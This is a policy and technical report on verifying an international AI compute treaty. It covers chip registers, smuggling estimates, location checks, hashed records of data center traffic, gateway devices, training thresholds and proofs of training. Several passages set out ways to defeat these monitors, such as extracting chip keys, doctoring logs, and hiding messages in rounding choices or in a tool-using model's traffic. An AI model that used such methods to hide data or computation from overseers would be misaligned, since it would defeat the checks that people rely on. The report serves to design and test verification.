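| | Energy monitoring | Put the data center inside a power plant |
| | Customs data | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
| | Financial intelligence | Buy through shell companies |
| Entry to sites | Data center inspections | Hide hardware, or doctor the logs |
| | Chip factory inspections | Hide production capacity |
| | AI developer inspections | Move the work to an organisation not registered as a developer |
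| Rules on chip design | Location tracking | Alter the chip, or fake its location |
| | Reports by the chip of forbidden use | Alter the chip's built-in software |

The methods that need no permission are available today, and states have used most of them for decades, but they also miss the most. Commercial satellites can detect objects less than a metre across, including the cooling equipment that distinguishes a data center from other large buildings. Infrared cameras can detect the heat a data center gives off. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Even above that size, an image is unlikely to show whether the machines inside are AI chips. Epoch AI combined satellite images with building permits and company documents, and the sites it identified house 15% of the world's chips. It looked for the largest and most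 visible sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency would presumably do better.

Power records help because electricity limits how much computing a building can do. Governments also regard them as less sensitive than other intelligence and may share them more readily. But inspectors cannot tell from a meter reading whether a training run is forbidden or permitted, and a state can generate power off the public grid. Scher and Thiergart mention that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens of megawatts or more. The computing that chips can do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so the same secret calculation needs less power and becomes harder to detect.

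China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes an attempt by C4ADS, a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, to find individual shipments. C4ADS identified only $13.4 million of restricted chips moving through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and some of the records had no weight or freight cost. The two studies cover different routes, but the contrast suggests that customs data can show that billions of dollars' worth of servers are missing without showing which warehouse to search. Customs data also omits chips that a country makes for itself.

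A whistleblower can reveal where an undeclared data center is and what the project is for. Money encourages people to come forward. American law gives those who report securities fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds shared $83 million. In May 2026, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report chip smuggling. Rewards probably work better against companies than against a security service that can isolate its staff and punish their families. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, so that employees can speak to inspectors without having to seek them out.

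### What smuggling reveals about chip accounting

US export controls, which aim to keep certain chips out of China, are the closest thing to a real-world test of chip accounting. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports Juniewicz's estimate for Epoch AI that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 4% of the 15 million H100-equivalents then in the world. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis gave a higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips. SemiAnalysis did not publish a chip count, but Tom's Hardware calculates that this could mean 1.5 million recent chips or 2.1 million older ones.

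Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips alone make up around a third of it, and possibly most. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of China's compute, China has about two million in total, or roughly an eighth of the world's supply, though every number in that calculation is uncertain.

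Fewer chips might go untracked under a treaty than under export controls, since the Chinese government would be a party and would have agreed to inspections. But if that government decided to cheat, it could hide chips better than smugglers can. Much depends on the opening declaration. The AI Futures Project forecasts that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, which would require finding most of the smuggled ones. An honest Chinese declaration would include chips obtained in breach of American law, so some kind of amnesty seems unavoidable.

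### Chips that report their location

Inspectors would have less to do if a chip's location could be verified remotely. The leading method estimates distance from the time a message takes to travel. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply but not speed it up. A chip in Shanghai, 3,800 kilometres away, could not pass for one in Singapore because its reply would take at least 38 milliseconds.

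The method fails if someone extracts the key, because they can install it in a cheap device in Singapore that responds on time while the chip is used in Shanghai. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips would probably not withstand attacks by the most capable states, and in 2024 they expected more secure designs to take at least two years. A faster option would be to enclose existing chips, each with a small secure processor, in a case that destroys the chip if someone opens it. They estimated that the case would take one or two years to develop and another year to fit, but inspectors would still have to find the chips first. Chips without an internet connection, probably including many military ones, cannot respond.

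The method looks more promising for catching smugglers. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judges a software-only version feasible and fairly cheap, and would pair it with a central register. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, favours a central system of timed messages run by a certified third party, with inspectors following up suspicious results. It expects useful leads at a feasible cost, but warns that the shortcomings have received too little attention.

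Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale and that a location means little by itself, because a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The second point is true, but inspectors under a treaty would use location to decide where to go, and could then ask about the customer. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the tracking feature would give attackers a new way in. This objection is more serious for a treaty than for export controls, because each state would install the feature in its own most important computers.

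The dispute over whether chip tracking is feasible is fading. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the bill to require it, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, though they did not put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. On November 30 the company announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States, which rent out its chips, to adopt software that can track the location of processors for American government audits. Such software can work when a customer wants to keep buying chips, but it may not work against a state that controls the machine and wants to deceive the auditor.

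The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the bill's last congressional gatekeeper agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, which Congress had yet to pass. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and accepts "periodic" audits, which might let an owner move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the chemical weapons treaty provides for short-notice inspections for much the same reason. The act would also not cover chips that stay in the United States or chips made by Chinese companies, and a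 treaty would have to cover both.

### Would a chip register lead to general surveillance?

Several critics of Plan A, which would register nearly all AI chips, called it a "global panopticon". The worry is understandable, because a government that must know where every powerful chip is will want the right to search for missing ones and may later extend the register to smaller machines.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall in much the same way. The factories that make them and the pharmacies that buy them register with the government and admit inspectors. The system causes paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14 and few people would call it a dystopia. He expects Plan A to make the chip industry more tightly regulated than about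 95% of industries, with little effect on anyone else. Ordinary laptops don't contain anything like an H100, which costs about $40,000.

Alexander's comparison with controlled medicines is fair for a register of data center chips, and may even understate his case, because patients number in the millions while five companies own most of the chips. It works less well for rules that go beyond a register. Alexander says pharmacies must enter each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The equivalent for AI would be a record of who rents computing power, and perhaps what they do with it. A treaty against misuse might need such a record, though a chip register does not.

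Medicine controls can work even if some pills go missing, whereas a treaty that loses track of 5% of chips may fail completely. That puts pressure on a government to search harder. Alexander himself says the effort to suppress cocaine led to no-knock raids, street searches and drug cartels. Six-megawatt clusters are harder to hide than bags of powder, so the search for chips should be much less intrusive, but critics have reason to fear the search rather than the paperwork. Plan A would also eventually let either Washington or Beijing halt the chips remotely, a power that no foreign government has over American pharmacies.

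Alexander adds that the Trump administration imposed comparable checks on chip buyers in January 2026 and that hardly anyone objected. But those checks were conditions for selling certain chips to China, and registering every large domestic buyer would go much further. He concedes that Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030 and might tax consumer hardware if production roughly doubled from its present level.

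The strongest version of the objection concerns the future. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. They expect monitoring to spread to smaller amounts of compute over time, and warn that it could infringe privacy if it had to include consumer machines. Alexander thinks makers could redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI, which would avoid a register of laptops. If that proved impossible, the register would cover ordinary computer owners, and the comparison with pharmacies would no longer be reassuring.

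## How a data center can prove what it computed without revealing it

Enforcing rules on training, fine-tuning and inference also requires evidence of what the registered chips compute, and researchers have designed a way to provide it without revealing code, data or model weights. The company that runs the chips would record its work in a form it could not alter later, and the other state would check randomly chosen parts of the record without reading them. The same equipment would work for all three stages. Nobody is known to have built a complete version.

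### One check, step by step

Suppose a company declares that one rack of chips spent an hour on Tuesday fine-tuning a model for a bank. The Verifier wants to know whether this is true and whether the treaty allows it.

During that hour, hardware in the data center records the files that enter and leave the rack: the model's starting weights, the training code, the bank's data and the new weights. It puts each file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. Changing one letter of the bank's data would give a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to construct a second file with the same string, so the string serves as a cryptographic commitment to the file. The company keeps the files, and the Verifier receives the strings straight away but cannot work out the files from them.

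Weeks later, the Verifier picks that hour at random from everything the company has recorded. The company could not have known which hours the Verifier would choose, and it can no longer change any file without breaking the match with the string.

The company encrypts the files for that hour and sends them to a neutral data center that both states have inspected and guard. Computers there hash the files again and compare the results with the original strings. If they match, the computers check whether the declaration was true by repeating the fine-tuning and comparing the resulting weights with those the company recorded. They then run the Verifier's own tests, which might search the data for genetic sequences that the treaty bans. Both states learn only whether the hour passed or failed, and the computers delete the files.

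Random selection keeps the number of checks manageable, as it does when inspectors sample chips. If a share *p* of the records is false and the Verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching a Prover who misreports one record in a thousand.

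Smaller violations take more checks to find. Suppose every record in the hypothetical country with a million chips covers the same amount of chip-time. The large training run would take up 0.8% of the year's records, so about 380 checks would give a 95% chance of finding it. The fine-tuning run is a thousand times smaller, so the same chance of finding it would take about 380,000 checks. If each record covered one chip for one hour, repeating the computation in 380,000 records would keep only about 43 chips busy for a year. Moving and guarding the files would probably be harder, since the neutral data center needs a model's weights to repeat any of that model's computations.

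Sampling can find false records but not missing ones. The hardware therefore has to make recording unavoidable, and the Verifier has to check that the records account for all the time the chips were available.

To stop a company from using a forbidden model before the check, Harack and colleagues suggest that the data center could encrypt a finished model with two keys, one from each state. The company could use the model only after the Verifier completed its checks and released its key. This would make cheating much less useful, but it would also let the Verifier delay a rival's most valuable product, so states might accept it only for the largest models.

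### Two ways to make the commitments reliable

The strings are useful only if they describe what the chips really did. Harack and colleagues propose two ways to ensure this, one using features that some AI chips already have and the other using new devices on the network cables.

The first is confidential computing. Each chip contains a secret key. When a job starts, the chip uses the key to sign a statement of which code is running, and the Verifier can check the signature from anywhere. If the code includes an instruction to hash all inputs and outputs, the Verifier knows that genuine chips made the commitments in the agreed way. The chip also hides the data from everyone else, including the data center's operators. Nvidia offers confidential computing on its Hopper and Blackwell chips.

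Sources disagree about whether confidential computing works at the scale AI needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that current versions do not support jobs that use several chips at once, which would exclude nearly all large models. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia advertises Blackwell as able to do confidential computing across large clusters at close to normal speed. Both claims rest on weak evidence, since the first is taken from an earlier work and the second is an advertisement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the research group behind the Harack report, considers the technology usable today on a limited scale for computations that are not very sensitive. For the most sensitive ones, it expects that states will need to invest seriously in security.

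The second approach records what passes along the cables without looking inside the AI chips. Chips that work together exchange so much data that Harack and colleagues doubt anyone could record every link. They would put recording devices around each pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips, and at the edge of the data center. A Prover would then have to defeat at least two devices to send anything out digitally without leaving a trace.

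Cankaya and colleagues have designed in detail the device at the edge, which they call a Secure Gateway Device. The Verifier state worries that the Prover state will slip results past the device, and the Prover worries that the device will leak secrets to the Verifier. A chip that both states trusted would solve the problem, but nobody knows how to make one that two hostile governments would trust.

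Their design does not need such a chip. Each side supplies some of the parts, and optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any electronics, give each side a copy of what the other side's parts transmit. The Prover can see every string sent to the Verifier and confirm that nothing else goes with it. When the device needs a random number, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result. The device also overwrites the parts of each data packet where someone could hide a message, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals as little as possible.

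States could use both approaches together, so a cheat would have to defeat two kinds of hardware. They could also use network devices alone in the Prover's data centers, because Harack and colleagues consider confidential computing strictly necessary only in the neutral data center. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes not relying on it even there. Each state would bring computers it trusts, both sets would repeat the calculation, and the states would compare the answers under controlled conditions.

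Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a possible replacement for the neutral data center if the technology matures. These are mathematical proofs that a statement about secret data is true, and they reveal nothing else about the data. For now, they require far too much computation for routine use on AI models.

### On the chip or beside it

Some chips already support confidential computing, but adding a new feature to AI chips would be slow. Harack and colleagues expect that, once designers such as Nvidia and Huawei have agreed to cooperate, new chips will take several years to replace enough of the old ones.

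Even then, neither state could be sure what the other's chips contain. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. The only known way to map them all is to photograph one layer, strip it off and photograph the next, which destroys the chip. Finding nothing wrong with one chip also proves little about the others in the shipment, because no one knows how to show that two chips are identical. Inspectors could watch the chips being made instead, but they would see some of the most valuable trade secrets in the world.

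Devices beside the chip avoid much of this difficulty. They can have a narrow purpose and use older, simpler chips, which inspectors can examine or the two states can make together. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy such devices after as little as several months of focused work. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration model of their gateway in a few months with fairly cheap parts. Fitting tested devices to every large data center would take much more work.

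Flaws would also be easier to fix in a network device than in an AI chip. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw in a chip they have already sold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, calculates that replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacing a faulty network device would leave the AI chips in place.

The disadvantage of external devices is that the Verifier has to infer what a chip is doing from the data going in and out, which leaves more room for error and deception. External devices still seem the better basis for verification between two rivals, because a signature from a chip proves little to a government that suspects the chip's maker. Confidential computing can provide a second check where chips already have it.

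### Six means of checking, and why states would combine them

Baker and colleagues consider rules on activities that use thousands of AI chips for months. They divide the Verifier's task into four questions. Did the Prover do the work it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did the declared chips do anything else? Does the Prover have undeclared chips? They describe six ways to check, each of which could in principle help answer all four questions.

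| Means | What it could catch | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Work that differs from the declaration, according to records the chips have signed | The features may be insecure, and the chips are expensive to replace |
| Devices on network links | Data traffic that the declared work does not explain | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chips |
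| Sensors, such as power meters, with repeat calculations | Results that nobody can reproduce, or computing that the declared work does not account for | Some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programs | Any violation that a willing member of staff knows about | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict one another | Some people lie well |
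| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Other countries may be unable to confirm the evidence |

Secured computers repeat samples of the declared work to check that it is genuine and measure how much computing it took. Power meter readings give an estimate of the total computing done in the building. If the declared work accounts for only 70% of that estimate, the Verifier has reason to ask about the rest.

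Baker and colleagues say a verification regime is only as strong as its weakest link. A state that wants to cheat needs only one gap, so excellent checks on declared work are no help if it can run undeclared work on the same chips. Using several methods to check each question also protects against the failure of any one of them. A state that forged a chip's signature would still have to tamper with the power meter, and doing both would not stop a technician from talking to an inspector.

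The protection this gives depends on whether the means fail for different reasons. If three of them each missed a violation 30% of the time, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But network devices and sensors might send their data to the same secure building for analysis, and a successful attack there could defeat both, which would raise the chance that all three miss a violation.

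Verification methods that rely on people need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend heavily on staff and spies, whose effectiveness is hard to estimate in advance.

### Why a repeated calculation may not match

The check on the bank's model assumed that repeating the fine-tuning would produce the same weights. The weights may differ slightly even if everyone is honest, because computers round numbers.

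A computer that keeps only three digits can get either 100 or 101 when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the order. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 up to 101. AI chips keep more digits but perform vast numbers of additions in parallel, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling together. When a model writes text, a tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words it picks, and the rest of the reply may then change too.

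A Verifier who insisted on an exact match would therefore accuse honest companies. But if the Verifier accepts close matches, a dishonest company can hide a message in its choice among the acceptable answers.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that at most about 0.1 bits per token could escape this way when the Verifier repeats the calculation, compared with about 17 bits when nobody checks. The estimate draws on tests of one open-weight model. At 0.1 bits per token, a data center with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak about 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days, hidden in ordinary replies. This is a worst case in which every chip is serving users and the Prover controls every reply, but it is still by far the largest leak they expect to remain in their design. Falsely reporting hardware failures, by comparison, could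 leak only about a thousand bits a day.

The best remedy is to make the calculation exactly repeatable. Many systems already give identical results when the type of chip, the software and the grouping of requests stay the same. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that keeps results the same even when the grouping changes, apparently with little loss of speed. The Prover would have to record the chips, software and grouping it used, and the neutral data center would need either the same chips or software that imitates them exactly. Alternatively, a device could add enough random noise to the model's choices to scramble a hidden message without making the replies noticeably worse. Cankaya and colleagues treat both approaches as unfinished research. Similar small differences complicate the proofs of training that a limit on training runs would need.

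### What engineers have tested so far

Confidential computing has come closest to the full procedure. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests on AI. The pilot suggests the method can work between organisations that want it to succeed, but it did not involve one government trying to deceive another.

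The gateway exists only as a design and a simulation. Cankaya and colleagues processed about 39 million bits a second in software, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion, roughly 2,500 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because other engineers have built equipment that rewrites traffic at the full rate of such a link. The gateway would delay data by 10 to 100 milliseconds, and a model needs about 30 milliseconds to produce each token, so users might hardly notice. Its designers call for building the device and hiring experts to attack it, but nobody has done either yet.

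Other researchers have worked on sensors. A June 2026 summary from MIRI describes software that detects whether a chip is training a model by looking at signs such as its memory use and power consumption, without reading what is on the chip. It also describes a way to build detectors for training that someone has tried to disguise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip. The measurements cover training, inference and work unrelated to AI, as well as training hidden within a service that supposedly only answered users.

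That last case is the important one for a treaty, because a cheat would try to make forbidden work look normal. Another advantage of measuring current is that an instrument outside the chip can do it. But detecting hidden training is much easier on one chip in a laboratory than in a building with 29,000 of them, where the owner may know how the detector works and adjust the workload to fool it.

Few people work on these problems. When FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on them in May 2026, just over 100 researchers and engineers took part, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

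### What might fail against a state

A state that sets out to cheat has advantages that ordinary hackers lack. It controls the building, can take the hardware apart and may have years to find a weakness.

The security features of today's chips were not designed to resist a state. Nvidia does not intend those on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Baker and colleagues report several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated the security features of leading companies, and Intel counted 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable features. Some products have improved, including the iPhone, whose recent software has resisted publicly known attacks. But if a state extracted a chip's secret key, it could sign false statements that looked genuine.

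Cameras and inspections would make tampering riskier, but technicians need to open the machines regularly. Meta reported about one failure per 50,000 chip-hours when it trained its Llama 3 model. At that rate, the building with 29,000 chips would have about 14 failures a day. Each repair is a chance to bring in different hardware. Harack and colleagues suggest having an inspector present for every repair, though they do not know how much this would slow the work.

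The gateway has a different weakness, since it is useful only if all information leaves through it. A hidden radio or signals sent through the power supply would bypass it, and small devices are hard to rule out. The gateway also does not prevent secret work inside the building. It makes large results hard to remove, but a forbidden calculation could still be worth running if its answer is only a few words long. Cankaya and colleagues therefore also want devices on the cables between the chips.

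Models that use the internet are even harder to verify. Harack and colleagues warn that their procedure is not enough on its own when a model uses outside tools, because the model can send and receive hidden data while it works. They say this problem may be impossible to solve. The limitation is serious because companies now sell models that browse the web and operate other programs.

The neutral data center would be the most attractive target because it would hold secrets from both sides. Harack and colleagues would put it in a country not closely aligned with either party. Nothing could enter or leave without both parties' consent, and each might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers if someone attacked the building. Baker and colleagues describe a similar facility in which the Verifier provides and operates the computers in an inner room, while the Prover controls the outer room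 and searches everyone who leaves.

Harack and colleagues say that construction could begin now, but that some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. They also say that no civilian AI data center is thought to be secure against a serious attack by a capable state. A small facility used only for checks would be easier to protect than a commercial one, partly because it could operate without a connection to outside networks. However, disconnecting it would make it harder for the two governments to monitor the building from outside, which they also need to do.

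### What the results themselves can reveal

Even if every device works perfectly, the answers the Verifier receives reveal some information. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, argues that a rival could combine narrow compliance reports with other evidence to learn things the reports were not meant to disclose. The other evidence could include satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications. A series of reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of which chips are available, and when they fail, might show how reliable a country's computing is in a crisis. The Verifier can also keep the reports and analyse them again years later with better AI, so the Prover has to guess what future systems will be able to infer.

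Detailed power readings can help expose hidden training, but they could also help a spy steal data. Harack and colleagues note that someone who measures a chip's power use a thousand times a second can extract data from it even when it uses confidential computing.

Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. A filterable channel would reveal compliance and little else, and the inspected state could confirm what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. The gateway's optical splitters, for example, let the Prover see everything that goes to the Verifier. Sensors could take readings less often, or send them only to the neutral data center.

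Limiting each result to pass or fail greatly reduces the leak but does not eliminate it. A Verifier whose tests are secret could use one to learn something unrelated, such as whether a certain weapon appears in the data. The 380,000 checks needed to find a small fine-tuning run could in theory return 380,000 such answers, as much information as about 8,000 words of text. Baker and colleagues suggest that software approved by both sides could restrict the tests, for example by letting them run a model but not read its weights. The Verifier could also show its tests to the Prover, but that would make them easier to cheat.

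The neutral data center could release one verdict for a whole month of checks, which would reveal much less. But if the verdict was a failure, the Verifier would not know whether it had found a secret weapons project or a rounding error. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors then examine the disputed files inside the neutral data center and report only a yes or no. Microsoft and Huawei have set a precedent by letting governments examine their source code in controlled rooms. The assessors would remember what they saw even if the facility erased its computers afterwards, so Harack and colleagues consider banning them from working for any government or major AI company for several years. They also mention keeping assessors in isolation for years, but think this would be unworkable in most cases.

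## Rules on training runs

Counting chips and checking what they run is useful only if the treaty specifies which training runs it restricts. Most laws and proposals set the threshold as a number of FLOP, because a Verifier can add up chip-time more easily than it can judge whether a model is dangerous.

### Kinds of rule

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit 2023) lists what a Verifier could learn by monitoring a training run: how much compute it used, what was in the data, which methods and settings the developer chose, and how the model scored on tests. A treaty could restrict any of these. For example, it could forbid training on code for breaking into computers, or limit reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a good score. Harack and colleagues mention a possible ban on reinforcement learning methods that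 produce systems able to plan far ahead. Shavit suggests that rules could also be combined, so that a model with more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on writing code might have to stay below a set score on some test.

Limits on training data may be less effective than intended. Harack and colleagues warn that even if a developer removed everything about weapons from the data, a model might still work out something dangerous from widely known chemistry and biology.

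The treaty also has to specify what happens when a training run exceeds the threshold. It might require the developer to declare the run, ask for permission or add safety measures, or it might ban the run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the thresholds in the main laws and in the draft treaty from MIRI, where Rahman works.

| Rule | Status | Threshold in FLOP | Consequence above it |
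| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Regional law, in force | 10²⁵ | Safety evaluations and attempts to make the model misbehave |
| California's SB 53 | State law, in force | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million |
| US Executive Order 14110 | In force October 2023 to January 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological sequence data | Report to the government |
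| MIRI's draft, Article IV | Proposal | 10²² | Report in advance and wait for approval |
| | | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for training after the initial run | Ban |

The European and Californian laws bind developers, but they set no maximum model size and give foreign governments no right of inspection. Treaty caps exist only as drafts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. MIRI's later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

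Some existing models fall between these thresholds, according to Rahman's figures, some of which are estimates by Epoch AI. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the European threshold but more than three times MIRI's limit. GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-5 are all above the European threshold, but GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is still below California's.

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require governments to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. For a declared run, the government would send the treaty's agency all the training code and an estimate of the compute, and would let the agency's staff examine the data under supervision. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the developer could start, although the agency could extend its deadline repeatedly. Anyone could train freely below 10²² FLOP. The agency's executive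 council could, by a two-thirds vote, exempt safe activities such as training for self-driving cars or medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

Take chips that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and that developers keep 40% busy, as in the made-up example. In 90 days, 100,000 of them perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 320 such chips over the same period. A lower threshold therefore brings many more sites under inspection and requires stricter accounting. The next table shows this for the hypothetical country with a million chips, along with the number of chips inspectors would have to examine each year to police a worldwide stock of 20 million.

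| Threshold | Chips needed for 90 days | Share of the country's yearly chip-time | Chips to inspect worldwide each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 0.8% | 15,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 0.08% | 150,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.008% | 1.5 million |

The last column uses a formula from Shavit, who supposes that each chip saves a record of its work at random moments, about once every ten days. A chip that spent a month on a forbidden run would then have a 95% chance of holding at least one record of it. Shavit cautiously assumes that cheats would keep their chips fully busy, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days would use about 39,000 chips, or 0.19% of the world's stock. Inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding the run if they examined roughly 1,250 randomly chosen chips a month, according to the sampling formula used earlier with *p* = 0.95 × 0.0019.

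Shavit guesses that one inspector could check at least a thousand chips a year. At that rate, about 15 inspectors could enforce a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but a threshold of 10²⁴ would require 1,500. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit's method guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the threshold, because a record from the first half of a run doesn't prove that the developer went on to exceed the limit.

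Satellites help only with the largest data centers. The smallest they detect reliably have roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents and would reach 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. They can't reliably detect a building with 320 chips, which draws less than half a megawatt. MIRI's draft would therefore require states to register and monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. One unregistered group of 16 would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but several groups working together would take much less time.

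### Checks before, during and after a run

Harack and colleagues divide verification by when it happens. Before a run, the Verifier can examine a training plan, which contains the data, algorithms, settings, and either the starting weights or a verifiable source of random numbers for creating them. Anyone with the plan and enough chips could produce nearly the same model, so developers would guard the plan as closely as the model itself. They would submit it inside a facility that both states had verified.

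If the plan passed, the developer would receive a digital licence that unlocked its chips for that plan only. Rahman describes a related design in which every chip stops working when its licence expires, unless an authority renews it. Chips already in use lack this feature, and engineers could add it only to those with suitable built-in software.

Licences can prevent a violation, which later checks cannot. But whoever issues them can also stop a rival's whole AI industry by withholding them. Harack and colleagues note that either state could physically control the licensing system, and that the choice changes its political meaning. If the Prover controlled it, it could presumably override a refusal, but the Verifier would notice. Two hostile governments would probably accept a Prover-controlled system first, even though it would only detect violations.

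Checks during a run can catch what was not predicted in the plan. The Verifier can test successive versions of the model and have the developer stop if a dangerous ability appears. MIRI's draft would let its agency request these versions and order a pause. The tests would have to be automatic and inexpensive to run because they would be repeated many times. Sending every version to a separate building would slow the training, but testing on the developer's own machines might let the developer read the tests and prepare for them.

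After the run, the Verifier can take its time because it has both the finished model and the training transcript, but a forbidden model may already exist by then. The two-key encryption described earlier would reduce that danger. Harack and colleagues add that states could start with checks after the run and gradually move them earlier.

### Proving how a model was trained

A company could train a model on forbidden data and then hand over the transcript of a different, compliant run. The Verifier therefore needs a proof of training, meaning evidence that a given transcript produced a given model.

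Under Shavit's proposal, built-in software briefly freezes each chip at random moments, copies the weights in its memory and stores a hash of them. A large model is spread across many chips, so each copy is only a fragment. Later, inspectors pick chips at random, read the stored hashes, and require the company to supply a training transcript that would have led to each fragment. A fragment contains millions of numbers or more, so nobody could produce it by luck, and the company has to hand over either the true transcript or a very good forgery.

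Repeating the whole run would expose most forgeries, but it would take as much computing as the original. It might also give different weights because of the small rounding differences described earlier, which *Hawkeye* (2026) notes can build up over a full run. By contrast, *SciCheck* (2026) explains that a few steps of training are nearly reproducible if the developer has committed to the starting weights and the order of the data.

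The Verifier can therefore repeat selected stretches. Suppose the transcript claims that one stretch moved the weights from A to B, and the Verifier's repetition moves them from A to C. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the mismatch as

distance from B to C ÷ average of (distance from A to B, distance from A to C).

For an honest record, the result is close to zero because B and C are much closer to each other than to A. The Verifier must still choose how large a mismatch to tolerate.

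Repeating every stretch of training would take too much computation, so Choi and colleagues looked for a less demanding test that could cover the whole run. They found that a language model briefly memorises the text it has just trained on, and predicts it better than comparable unseen text until the effect fades. If a company claims that its model trained on certain documents between the ninth and tenth saved versions, the tenth should predict them unusually well and the ninth should not.

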